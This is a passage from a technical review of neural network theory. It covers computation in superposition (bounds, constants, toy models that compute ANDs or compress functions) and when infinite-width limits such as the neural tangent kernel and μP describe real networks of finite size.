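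This is compatible with the first construction of Hänni and colleagues, whose width is only a power of log m, because that construction receives each feature on its own input line and uses a separate read-off for each AND. Much of the information that distinguishes the outputs is therefore outside the d neurons. Adler and Shavit require the inputs and outputs to be in superposition as well.

The bound also depends on the order of the outputs. If they can be in any order, the bound becomes weaker, and for the full all-pairs task it disappears, because there is only one set of all pairs.

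Adler and Shavit prove an upper bound by constructing networks that compute any q chosen ANDs without error as long as at most two features are active. The networks have a fixed number of layers, O(√q·log q) neurons per layer and O(q·log² q) parameters. (One version of the abstract puts the logarithm under the square root, but the proofs and the ICLR 2026 abstract put it outside.) The parameter count is within a factor of log q of the lower bound. Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's parameter count is a good estimate of how many features it computes.

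The main technique assigns each AND its own random set of neurons and sends both inputs to those neurons. This works when each feature appears in few ANDs, but a feature in more than q^(1/4) of them (about 32 when q is a million) needs a different method.

At 8.4 million outputs, √q·ln q is about 46,000, so the construction uses fewer neurons than one per AND if its hidden constant is below about 180. But allowing v active features multiplies the width by O(v·2^v·log m). For ten active features and 4,096 inputs, that factor is about 85,000 with its constant set to 1. On the all-pairs task, the construction then saves neurons only above about 25 trillion outputs, or seven million input features. Adler and Shavit list this exponential dependence on v among the limitations of their work.

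### Errors grow from layer to layer

A deep network computes with the outputs of earlier layers, including their errors. If each layer multiplies the error it receives, the error grows exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by placing an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs.

The correction layer reads each feature and writes it, with random signs, to a random set of about √(d/k) neurons. If the features were binary and free of errors, each neuron would receive a whole number. Errors shift that number slightly, and a staircase-shaped function built from eight ReLUs rounds it back. This works if the combined error at each neuron stays below 1/3. The features must also be binary, because with continuous features the correct value may not be a whole number.

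A network of these layers with width d = Õ(m^(2/3)·k²) can compute a circuit with m logic gates per layer and any depth polynomial in m, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. For fixed k, the number of gates per layer can therefore grow roughly as d^1.5.

Each correction layer must leave errors small enough for the next layer to remove. With all unstated constants set to 1, this requires m to be below d^1.5/(k^1.5·(ln d)²). For a width of d = 4,096 and k = 2 active features, the limit is about 1,340 features, fewer than the layer has neurons. The limit exceeds the number of neurons only above a width of about 170,000. Better constants could change these figures considerably.

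*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extended the idea from logic gates to whole networks. It describes how to pack T small networks, or circuits, into one large network when only k of them are active on any input. Each small neuron has copies spread over many large neurons, and averaging the copies recovers its value. If each circuit has n parameters, the large network needs Õ(kTn) parameters, so the number of circuits it can hold grows with its number of weights rather than its number of neurons.

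The argument assumed that the error was small after one layer and tried to show that it stayed small after the next, but that step was wrong. A notice added in August 2025 says that some of the mathematics was incorrect and links to a corrected version, *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), which explains that the errors in the original framework "blow up too much over multiple layers".

Error can grow from layer to layer because a circuit's weights remain in the large network even when the circuit is inactive. Active circuits leak signal into inactive ones that share their neurons, and in the next layer the weights of all T circuits can pass this noise back to the active ones. Without noise suppression, the error grows by a factor of order √(Tw/d) per layer, where w is the width of a circuit and d is the width of the large network. In superposition Tw is larger than d, so this factor is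 above 1 if the constant multiplying √(Tw/d) is above 1.

The corrected construction assigns neurons so that two circuits share at most one large neuron for each small one, and reshuffles the assignments at every layer. It also requires inactive circuits to ignore small inputs, so neurons that serve only inactive circuits stay at zero and block the noise. The mean squared error in an active circuit grows only in proportion to depth, and the network can hold Õ(d²/(k²w²)) circuits. The first post's main conclusion, that capacity grows with the number of parameters, therefore still holds.

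The largest errors appear only from the second layer onwards, so they can't occur in a toy model with a single computing layer, and training gives that model no pressure to suppress them.

*Rotations in Superposition* tested the corrected framework on a network with hand-written weights. Each circuit was four neurons wide and rotated a two-dimensional vector at each layer if an on-off variable was on. The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer, so giving each circuit its own neurons would allow 250 circuits. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the asymptotic formula gives 62,500 with one circuit active. The experiment used 557, which was already difficult.

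With one active circuit, the average error stayed below that of a trivial guess for four of the five rotations, but at least one circuit had failed by the third. With three active, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation.

The theory predicted small errors well, but large errors grew faster than predicted. Once the noise was strong enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons. One author wrote that the predictions hold when T·(w/d)² is below 0.004. For this network that means T below 250, which is the number of circuits that fit without superposition. If the same threshold held at a width of 12,288, it would allow about 38,000 circuits, against 3,072 without superposition. So this construction may become useful only in networks wider than the one tested.

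The authors suspect that language models contain fewer independent circuits than the theoretical limit, because related facts can share neurons. They describe their evidence as very early.

*Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a network that runs one active circuit at a time with zero error, so errors can't grow. The network divides each layer into blocks and uses large negative biases to switch off every block except the one in use. The author wanted "concrete numbers, not just asymptotics", and thought these would be hard to get if intermediate layers were noisy. The construction doesn't directly extend to several circuits active at once.

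### Finding the constants

In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked out the constants for a simpler question. Suppose a layer stores m features along random Gaussian directions, and k of them, chosen at random, are active. They calculated how wide the layer must be for the next one to read every pairwise AND correctly. This width, d, is the width of the stored vector only. Each AND has its own output unit, so a million features would need 500 billion output units. The result therefore concerns how accurately a network can read ANDs from a layer, and doesn't show that a small number of neurons can compute them all.

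The unit for features i and j adds the readings of both. Without interference, the sum is 2 if both are active, 1 if one is and 0 if neither is. The unit outputs an AND when the sum exceeds a threshold, which can be 1.5, the midpoint between 1 and 2, or an optimised value. The optimised threshold is slightly higher because the many inactive features produce larger extremes than the few active ones.

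Li and colleagues consider two standards of success. The stricter one requires the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero, and the other requires the probability of any wrong output to approach zero. The two thresholds and two standards give four critical widths, which are 16, 8, 4 and 2 times k·log m when log k is negligible beside log m.

The paper also gives fuller formulas that keep the log k terms. For the optimised threshold and the probability of any error, the critical width is k·(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))². The next table compares the simpler and fuller formulas for a million features with ten active.

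| Standard and threshold | Constant | Constant × k·ln m | Fuller formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors, midpoint | 16 | 2,210 | 2,579 |
| Any error, midpoint | 8 | 1,105 | 2,192 |
| Expected errors, optimised | 4 | 553 | 1,518 |
| Any error, optimised | 2 | 276 | 1,368 |

In the fuller formulas, the best case needs about half the width of the worst case, rather than the eighth implied by the simple constants. In the last row, the constant of 2 gives a fifth of the width that the fuller formula gives. For the two widths to agree within 10%, ln m must be about 3,800 times ln k. With ten active features, m would then have nearly 3,800 digits, so even a sharp constant can mislead when the network is far from the limit that the constant describes.

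The fuller formulas are also asymptotic, since they assume that k and m/k both grow without bound. For finite sizes, Li and colleagues replace the square roots with exact quantiles of the normal distribution, which lowers the two "any error" widths to about 1,457 and 739. These widths mark the middle of the transition from failure to success, where most networks in the paper's simulations still made at least one mistake, so a reliable layer would have to be wider.

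The two standards differ most clearly in a simulation with 1,024 active features and the midpoint threshold. It had 1,024⁶⁴ features in total, or about 5 × 10¹⁹², and a width of about 6.6 million. No computer could store that many directions, so Li and colleagues sampled only the largest and smallest readings, which determine whether any output is wrong and can be sampled exactly. Every output was correct in all 4,096 random draws, but the expected number of errors, which they calculated separately, was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

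Both results are correct because errors come in enormous groups. Each active feature takes part in an AND with every inactive feature. If its reading is far too high, it can push the sums for a vast number of those ANDs over the threshold at once. Such a draw is extremely rare, but it contains so many errors that it dominates the average. For example, an event with a probability of one in 10¹⁰ that causes 10³⁰ errors would add 10²⁰ to the expected count, and 4,096 draws would almost certainly miss it. The clean simulation shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one draw in a thousand contains an error, but it can't measure how many errors such a draw would contain.

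At less extreme sizes, the gap between the standards is smaller. With 1,024⁴ features (about a trillion), the expected number of errors falls to one at a width 23% above the middle of the transition. The choice of threshold matters more there. At a width of about 370,000, an optimised threshold gave entirely correct outputs in 3,984 of 4,096 draws, while the midpoint threshold did so in only two.

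All these widths assume that the active features are chosen independently of the directions that store them. Li and colleagues prove that the midpoint rule needs a width of order k²·log m when an adversary who knows the directions picks the worst combination of features. This is the same rate as the random-direction guarantee for reading single features on every input.

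## Do small trained networks use the circuits that the theorems describe?

Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer can compute more ANDs than it has neurons, but not that training will produce such a layer. To find out whether it does, researchers have studied networks small enough to inspect weight by weight, trained on tasks where they know exactly what the network has to compute. Some of these networks use circuits that resemble the theoretical ones, though with different proportions. Others solve the task in ways nobody had predicted, and in one prominent case the network relied on an accidental feature of its training data.

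### A network trained on every pairwise AND

Newgas's standard network in *Compressed Computation* has m = 100 binary inputs, exactly three of them active at a time, and d = 1,000 ReLU neurons. A linear read-out computes the AND of each pair of inputs from these neurons. There are 4,950 pairs, too many for each AND to have its own neuron. On any input, 3 pairs have both inputs active, 291 have one and 4,656 have none. The training loss gives these three groups equal total weight, since otherwise the network could get a low loss by always outputting 0. The loss also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

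Each neuron in the theoretical construction is connected to a random subset of the inputs, whereas each neuron in the trained network is connected to all of them, with weights that take only two values. Typical values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs get which value. These weights average nearly zero, so the other active inputs shift a neuron only slightly on average.

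For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes. Class A has weight 0.1 on both inputs, and class C has −0.25 on both. Class B1 has 0.1 on the first input and −0.25 on the second, and class B2 has the reverse. The table gives each class's output when no other input is active and the bias is 0.05.

| Neuron class | Neither input active | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
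| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly the AND. Adding classes A and C and subtracting the other two cancels any effect that depends on only one input. The remainder comes from the ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero. The read-out averages over all neurons in each class to reduce the noise from other active inputs.

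Every neuron therefore contributes to every AND. Networks over a wide range of widths used this design, even when they had enough neurons to give each AND its own. The same neurons can also compute other functions. For example, (20/3) × (B1 + B2 − 2C) gives the exclusive OR of the two inputs, which the network was not trained to compute.

The design depends on sparsity. With ten or more active inputs and few neurons, some networks learned to output roughly 0.4 times the number of active inputs in the pair instead of the AND. Others left the first layer at its random starting values and relied on the read-out.

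### The theoretical circuit at the same size

Newgas compares the two designs with asymptotic formulas, but at this size we can calculate the designs' outputs directly to investigate why training did not find the sparse circuit.

The sparse construction connects each neuron to each input with probability p = log² m/√d. With natural logarithms, p is 0.67 for m = 100 inputs and d = 1,000 neurons. Each neuron would connect to about 67 inputs, so the construction isn't sparse at this size. With base-2 logarithms, p would be 1.4, which isn't a valid probability.

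The construction reads out the AND of two inputs by averaging the roughly 450 neurons connected to both. When neither input is active, each of these neurons is still connected to about two of the three active inputs. After the bias of −1 and the ReLU, their average output is 3p − 1 + (1 − p)³, or 1.05, when it should be 0. The average is 2p when one input of the pair is active and 1 + p when both are.

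The next table compares these values with the learned circuit, using the typical weights above and including interference from other active inputs. Each ± gives the standard deviation over random choices of weights. Newgas does not report these figures, which assume independent weights.

| Active inputs in the pair | Correct output | Sparse construction | Learned circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.05 ± 0.04 | 0.00 ± 0.12 |
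| One | 0 | 1.34 ± 0.03 | 0.00 ± 0.06 |
| Both | 1 | 1.67 ± 0.02 | 1.05 ± 0.03 |

The sparse construction's outputs rise in nearly equal steps, so they mostly reflect the number of active inputs, and no shift or rescaling can turn them into an AND. A threshold at 1.5 would separate true ANDs from false ones, but only because exactly three inputs are always active. With four active, the output for a pair with one active member would average 2.01, which is higher than the output for a pair with both members active when only three inputs are active.

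Much of the error comes from the read-out. If we keep the same neurons but combine all four classes as the trained network does, and scale the result suitably, the averages become exactly 0, 0 and 1. The noise then rises to between 0.15 and 0.32, which is still well above the learned circuit's noise.

Newgas's explanation is that the dense circuit has less noise. Its variance is of order k²/d, where k is the number of active inputs, compared with k/(dp) for the sparse construction. The dense circuit should therefore have less noise when k is below about √d/log² m. If we set the unstated constants to 1, that limit is 1.5, but the experiment had three active inputs. The limit reaches 3 only at about 4,050 neurons, yet much narrower networks also learned the dense circuit.

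Newgas also gives variance formulas that keep most of the constants. At this size, they give the dense circuit about 64 times the variance of the sparse one. The standard deviations in the table differ much less, but the sparse circuit's is lower in every row, so noise can't explain why training didn't produce the sparse circuit. The sparse circuit fails because its average output is off by 0.67 to 1.34, an error the variance formulas leave out.

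With 100 inputs, the construction's average error doesn't fall to 0.1 until it has about 180,000 neurons, 36 times as many as it would have with one neuron per AND. But the large error comes from the formula for p, which Hänni and colleagues chose to make the proof work as m grows. With 1,000 neurons and p = 0.1, each pair would share about ten neurons, and the average outputs in the three cases would be 0.03, 0.20 and 1.10. That circuit would be usable, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.16 if the cases count equally, compared with 0.08 for the learned circuit.

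Weight decay probably also favours the dense circuit. Its penalty is proportional to the square of each weight, so a contribution spread over many small weights is penalised less than the same contribution concentrated in a few large ones.

### Gains that came from the labels

"Compressed computation" is also the name of a different toy model, which Dan Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 50 ReLU neurons and must compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, which are each usually zero and otherwise a random value between −1 and 1.

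Without superposition, the network's 50 neurons could compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignore the rest. Ignoring an active input gives a mean squared error of 1/6, so this naive solution has an average loss of 0.0833 per active input. The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, which suggested that it was computing all 100 functions.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the improvement to the labels. The original network embeds its inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, carries them past the neurons. The random directions overlap slightly, with a typical cosine of about 0.03, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others. The neurons have to compensate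 for this leak, so their real target is ReLU(x) + Mx, where the mixing matrix M describes the leak.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat the naive loss. With a random M, the loss fell steadily as the entries of M grew to about 0.03, then rose as they grew further. To test whether mixing had helped training reach a good solution that also worked without it, they continued training a network on clean labels after it had been trained with mixing. Its loss immediately returned to the naive level.

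The messier target is easier to fit because mixing makes some directions matter more than others. A layer of 50 neurons can write to at most 50 independent directions, and on clean labels all 100 are equally important. With mixing, the trained neurons concentrated on roughly the top 50. Bhagat and colleagues derived a set of weights from M alone. These weights beat 0.0833 for some sizes of M but did not beat the trained network's loss, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. The naive figure is strictly valid only for clean labels.

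### A different loss produces a shared code

Removing the residual connection was not enough to produce computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, also changed the training loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. Heimersheim had co-written the critique of the original model.

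A simpler linear problem shows why the choice of error measure matters. Suppose a network has to pass 100 numbers, one of them active, through 50 dimensions. It can keep 50 of the numbers exactly and drop the others, or share the dimensions evenly among all 100. Either way, the total squared error averages 0.5 for an input of strength 1. The fourth-power error averages 0.5 if the network drops half the numbers, but about 0.06 if it shares the dimensions, because sharing replaces a few large errors with many small ones.

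In the experiment, each of the 100 inputs was active 2% of the time. The network trained on squared error learned half the functions and ignored the others. The network trained on fourth-power error learned all 100 about equally well, and the standard deviation of its errors across features was 3% of their mean. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave a similarly even result. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times that of the network trained on fourth-power error.

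Each feature in this network has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that it switches on. Its weights to those neurons are about 0.34, and its weights to the rest are slightly negative. Each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codewords. The read-out is close to a scaled version of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the standard substitute for an inverse when a matrix has no exact one. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto another feature's codeword with the same number of neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature every time.

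Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then built networks by hand from this description. They kept the trained codewords but replaced all the weights with a formula that has only three adjustable numbers.

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codewords, three fitted numbers | 1.13 |
| Best designed codewords, three fitted numbers | 1.12 |
| Random codewords, three fitted numbers | 1.90 |
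| Half the functions exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |

The designed codewords, which have small, even overlaps, work as well as the trained ones, so the network's particular choice of neurons seems to matter little. However, no hand-built network in the comparison matched the trained network, and the researchers only partly understand why.

They call the result suggestive of the sparse binary codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed, but note that the task is different. Each feature connects to about 11% of the neurons, which doesn't match the theorem. Its formula for the connection probability, log² m/√d, gives 3.0 for 100 features and 50 neurons, and a probability can't exceed 1. Training apparently produced the same type of circuit at a size where the theorem's construction doesn't apply.

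*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* confirms on another family of tasks that the loss matters. It trained 400 small networks and calculated the largest number of features that can be active at once with some thresholded linear read-out still guaranteed to recover them all. This limit fell to 1 for networks trained on squared error, but grew with width from about 4.5 to 10.5 for those trained on fourth-power error. The paper fitted a formula to the limits at three widths and recorded its prediction for width 400, 10.79, before training those networks. The measured value was 10.51. But as the networks widened, their advantage over untrained random directions shrank from 42% to 18%, so results from the narrowest networks would have overstated the benefit of training at larger widths.

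A sparse code also appears in Gibson's *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026), where a network receives a few words from a large vocabulary and has to give each equal probability. The trained network assigns each word a small set of neurons, and its hidden layer marks every neuron assigned to at least one input word. The output then favours words whose neurons are all marked. This works like a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set.

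A Bloom filter always accepts members of its set, but it sometimes also accepts a non-member whose marks are all present by chance. The trained network made the same kind of error. It was nearly always accurate, but it occasionally gave an incorrect word about as much probability as the correct ones. Theorems that bound the error on every input would not capture the advantage of this design, because its errors are large, though rare. Gibson could not fully explain why the probabilities were so even, and had no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

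### Hand-built networks that memorise

Two interpretability researchers compared a trained network with one they had designed in advance. The task was to recognise eight athletes from their first and last names, and to reject mismatches such as "Peyton Ruth".

The design uses six neurons. Each one responds to four of the athletes, and each athlete activates a different set of three. A neuron fires only if it responds to both the first name and the surname. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, which is enough to pass a threshold of 2.5, but "Peyton Ruth" activates only two. The number of neurons is twice the base-2 logarithm of the number of people, so 64 people need only 12 neurons.

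The researchers then trained a network of the same size. Some of its neurons worked roughly as designed, but others formed pairs that used subtraction. Each first name has its own score, and the matching last name has the opposite score. "Babe" might be +1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" is +2 and "Manning" −2. Correct names sum to zero and activate neither neuron. "Peyton Ruth" sums to 1, which activates one of the two neurons and counts against the name.

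Two such neurons can memorise any number of people, provided that no first or last name appears twice, so the logarithmic design is far from optimal for this task. But memorising any number of people requires weights of unlimited precision. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 different values, so 16-bit scores can distinguish at most about that many people. Noise becomes a problem with far fewer people, because the gaps between scores shrink relative to the scores' size as people are added. Even in the small trained network, random changes of about 10% to the weights lowered accuracy.

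The subtraction method also gives only a yes or no, so a larger network that needed to look up facts about the athlete would still have to identify the athlete. The researchers had not expected training to find this method, and the problem they set rewarded a solution that might be useless inside a language model.

Other hand-built networks store arbitrary facts, such as a random label for every pair of words. In one set of experiments, the number of facts that hand-coded and trained networks could store with 90% accuracy grew with size at nearly the same rate, with fitted exponents of 1.93 and 1.97. But the hand-coded networks stored only about a tenth as many facts. Training their output weights with gradient descent narrowed the gap to a factor of about 3.5. When every answer had to be correct, the fully hand-coded networks stored only about 1/27 as many facts as the trained ones, and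 the gap widened with size.

Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) describes a construction that needs on the order of F log F weights to store F facts, which is the optimal rate. It stores 10 to 10,000 times as many facts as earlier constructions, but trained networks still store six to ten times as many as it does. A construction can therefore achieve the optimal rate and still leave most of a real network's capacity unexplained.

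### From toy models to language models

Newgas's network shows that training doesn't always find a sparse circuit, and the fourth-power experiment shows that it can find a shared one. Neither result shows how often these outcomes occur in large models. Changing the loss was enough to switch a small network between sharing neurons and ignoring half the task, and language models are trained on a different loss, the error in predicting the next word. Their features are also probably neither independent nor equally common, unlike the inputs in most of these experiments.

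Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a larger network of the same design, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, and its errors were again evenly spread. They treated this only as an indication of superposition, because they had not checked whether the larger network used the same codewords. Similarly, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that being able to decode a function from a layer doesn't show that training found the mechanism in a formal construction.

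Toy models can still help researchers test a measurement before using it on a larger model. Theories of deep computation in superposition predict that networks need to correct errors along feature directions. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for this by disturbing a language model's activations and modelling how the effect depends on the features involved. When the exponent in their model of the effect is 2, it can single out no more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it can't describe error correction for features in superposition. An exponent above 2 removes that restriction.

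The researchers first tried the method on a toy model with known features. The exponent was above 2 for the true feature directions and fell towards 2 as the direction was rotated away from them. In language models, the exponent was above 2 for directions found by three feature-finding methods and about 2 for random directions. These results are consistent with error correction, but they don't identify the circuit responsible.

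Larger systems sometimes behave in the opposite way to small networks. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, the small networks trained on fourth powers arranged their features better than random directions would. The paper applies the same worst-case test to 40 published sets of directions from trained models, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders. All 40 did worse than random sets of the same size, failing with 4 to 40 fewer features active. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model came much closer to the random arrangement, so the difference appears to come from what the model had learned.

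## When does the infinite-width limit describe a real network?

The theorems about superposition concern how many neurons a network needs as the number of features grows. Infinite-width theory instead keeps the task fixed and lets the number of neurons grow. Each neuron then contributes a smaller share of the output, and the randomness of the starting weights averages out, as it does for coin tosses in the central limit theorem. The resulting limit is often simple enough to solve, but it depends on how the size of the weights changes as the layer widens. The same architecture therefore has several infinite-width limits, and the network learns features in some of them but not in others.

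### Two limits for one architecture

Take a network with one hidden layer of d neurons and a single output:

f(x) = d^(−γ) · [a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a_dφ(w_d·x)]

Here wᵢ contains neuron i's input weights, aᵢ is its output weight, and φ is the ReLU or a similar function. The exponent γ controls how fast the output shrinks as the layer widens. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to move between the two main limits, at γ = 1/2 and γ = 1.

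At the start of training, the weights are random numbers of size about 1. The d terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum has size about √d. The output therefore has size about 1 if γ = 1/2 and about 1/√d if γ = 1.

During training the terms no longer cancel, because gradient descent moves every weight in a direction that reduces the loss. If each output weight changes by δ, the output changes by about d^(1−γ)·δ. With γ = 1/2, each weight must change by only about 1/√d to change the output by 1. At a width of 4,096, that is 1/64 of a typical weight, and it approaches zero as the width grows. With γ = 1, each weight must change by about 1 at any width. The same reasoning applies to the input weights.

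The case γ = 1/2 leads to the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. The NTK is a table with an entry for each pair of inputs, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for the other. If the weights barely move, the table keeps its starting values throughout training, and training reduces to a linear problem with an exact solution. In this regime, which theorists call lazy, the hidden activations barely change, so the network learns no features.

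The case γ = 1 is the mean-field limit, in which the neurons change substantially and learn features. For deep networks, Yang and Hu's maximal update parametrisation (μP) has the same effect. It sets each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that the change in activations from each training step neither vanishes nor explodes as the width grows.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) repeat a 2019 experiment and show both behaviours in a network of width 200. They multiplied the network's output by α/d, where d is the width, and trained the network to imitate one with three neurons. Mean-field scaling corresponds to α = 1, and NTK scaling to α = √d, about 14 here. With α = 0.1, the input weights grew and clustered around the smaller network's three directions. With α = 30, they barely moved, although the error still fell. So width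 alone doesn't determine which limit describes a network.

### Real networks and the lazy limit

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues tested the lazy limit on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Their fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 neurons. Their convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, had eight layers of 512 channels. Some of these used pooling, which averages each channel over the image before the final layer. In the basic comparison they used a small learning rate and no weight decay because the lazy theory assumes both.

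| Architecture | One network | Average of 64 networks | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 48% | 58% | 58% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 57% | 67% | 67% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80% | 84% | 77% |

In the first two rows, a single network is about ten percentage points less accurate than the limit, but averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different random starts closes the gap. The limit therefore predicts the accuracy of the averaged output well, but not that of a single network. In the last row, real networks are more accurate than the limit, and averaging widens the gap, so random variation between networks can't explain the difference.

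Ordinary training practices can also make a finite network perform differently from its infinite-width limit. Weight decay, a larger learning rate and early stopping raised the accuracy of one version of the convolutional network without pooling from 61% to 77%, well above the 67% of its infinite-width counterpart.

### Agreement when networks learn features

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of many widths with μP. On CIFAR-5m, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, networks only 128 channels wide nearly matched the loss of much wider ones throughout a full pass over five million images. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, networks needed a width of about 512 to do this. Transformers trained on Wikipedia text needed a width of about 4,000, which is a third of GPT-3's.

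Besides agreeing in average loss, wide networks gave similar outputs on individual test examples. Their attention patterns, which control how a transformer combines information from different words, also became nearly identical.

On the harder tasks, narrow networks fell behind wide ones as training went on, so the width needed to match the limit grows with training time. A single wide network still did better than many narrow networks averaged together. The gap was therefore a systematic error, unlike the random variation that Lee and colleagues removed by averaging.

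Vyas and colleagues used their widest network as a stand-in for the limit. Their results show that behaviour stopped changing with width, which is weaker evidence than a match with a calculated limit. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) directly compared finite networks trained with added noise to a calculated limit. With μP, the finite networks consistently matched the theoretical curves, while under NTK scaling the results changed with width. In theory, predictions under μP fluctuate around the limit by order 1/√d, with a constant that depends on the task.

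### Depth changes how wide is wide enough

The simplest infinite-width theories fix the number of layers, L, before letting the width, d, grow. This matters because random variation in the activations depends on depth as well as width. A plain ReLU network with random Gaussian weights can be scaled so that the squared length of its activations stays the same on average from layer to layer. Each layer then multiplies that squared length by the average of d independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 5, so the multiplier has mean 1 and variance 5/d. The multipliers of different layers are independent, so after L layers the mean square of the squared length, divided by the square of its mean, is exactly (1 + 5/d)^L, which is close to exp(5L/d).

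| Width d | Depth L | L/d | Standard deviation of squared length, relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 81% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1,140% |

Widening a network doesn't bring it closer to the infinite-width limit if its depth grows in proportion. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the NTK's variability at initialization depends on the ratio of depth L to width d. For the kernel's diagonal entries, the ratio of the second moment to the squared mean is exp(5L/d), up to constant factors. If depth and width grow together, the kernel therefore stays random at any size, and it can change during training. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) found that the main corrections to a network's predictions also scale as L/d. At a fixed depth, these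 corrections form a series in powers of 1/d, and *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) gives a method for calculating its terms.

Modern networks usually have residual connections. In these networks, dividing each layer's contribution by √L, where L is the number of layers, stops the variation from compounding with depth. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, compared such networks with their infinite limit on CIFAR-10. The error fell as 1/L + 1/d, where d is the width, both before training and after 30 passes through the data, so adding layers brought these networks closer to the limit.

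Training uses each layer's weights twice, once to compute the output and once to compute the gradients, which makes the activations and gradients correlated. At the start of training, this correlation disappears as the width grows. After some training, part of it remains even at infinite width, but Yao and colleagues proved that it becomes negligible as the depth grows.

### When data grow with width

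The lazy limit also assumes that neurons vastly outnumber training examples. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, contrast this limit with the proportional limit, in which the width and the number of examples grow together at a fixed ratio. The network's internal representations can depend on the training labels in the proportional limit, but not in their version of the lazy limit.

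Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, studied this limit for a network with one hidden layer and γ = 1/2. Training changes the similarity between the network's activations for any two images by only about 1/d. But these changes line up with the labels, and when added over all n² pairs, they shift the distance between the two classes' average activations by an amount that doesn't vanish in the limit.

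Corti and colleagues evaluated their formulas on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 images of planes and cars, the distance between the classes peaked at an intermediate level of training noise, and the peak nearly vanished when the labels were random. With 1,500 images and two images per neuron, training also changed the statistics of the input weights, and the change was not negligible compared with their starting values.

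Yet the average prediction has the same form as at infinite width, apart from one rescaled parameter. The activations and weights would reveal feature learning, but someone who tested only the predictions might conclude that the network had learned no features and that the lazy limit described it well.

Theories of average behaviour can also miss what a few unusual neurons do. Göring and colleagues built a model in which each neuron responds to the average effect of all the others (a mean-field approximation, which is different from mean-field scaling). They compared it with networks of 512 neurons trained on sparse parity, where the label is the product of a few of the input's many ±1 entries. The model predicted fairly well how much data the networks need before they suddenly start to learn the relevant entries. But after that point, the networks' error fell much faster than the model predicted.

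The model left out a feedback loop. Neurons that start slightly better aligned with the task receive larger updates, which improve their alignment further. As these neurons reduce the error, the others have less error to learn from and stay near their starting values. A few specialised neurons then account for most of what the network learns, and an average over identical neurons hides this. When Göring and colleagues let the model learn a separate weight variance for each input entry, its predictions closely matched the measured errors.

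*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) studies what a network learns in its first two training steps when the width, the amount of data and the input dimension d all grow together. The first step adds at most one learned direction to the weights. If the two steps' learning rates grow as d^α₁ and d^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2, the second step adds α₂/(1/2 − α₁) new directions, rounded down. Simulations supported the theory.

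This formula is hard to apply to a single network, because one learning rate has no unique exponent. At a width of 4,096, a learning rate of 28 can be written as d^0.4 or as 3.5·d^0.25. If both steps use this rate, the formula gives four new directions with the first exponent and one with the second. The exponent is defined only for a series of networks of different widths, with a rule for how the learning rate changes with width.

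### Tuning a small network to train a large one

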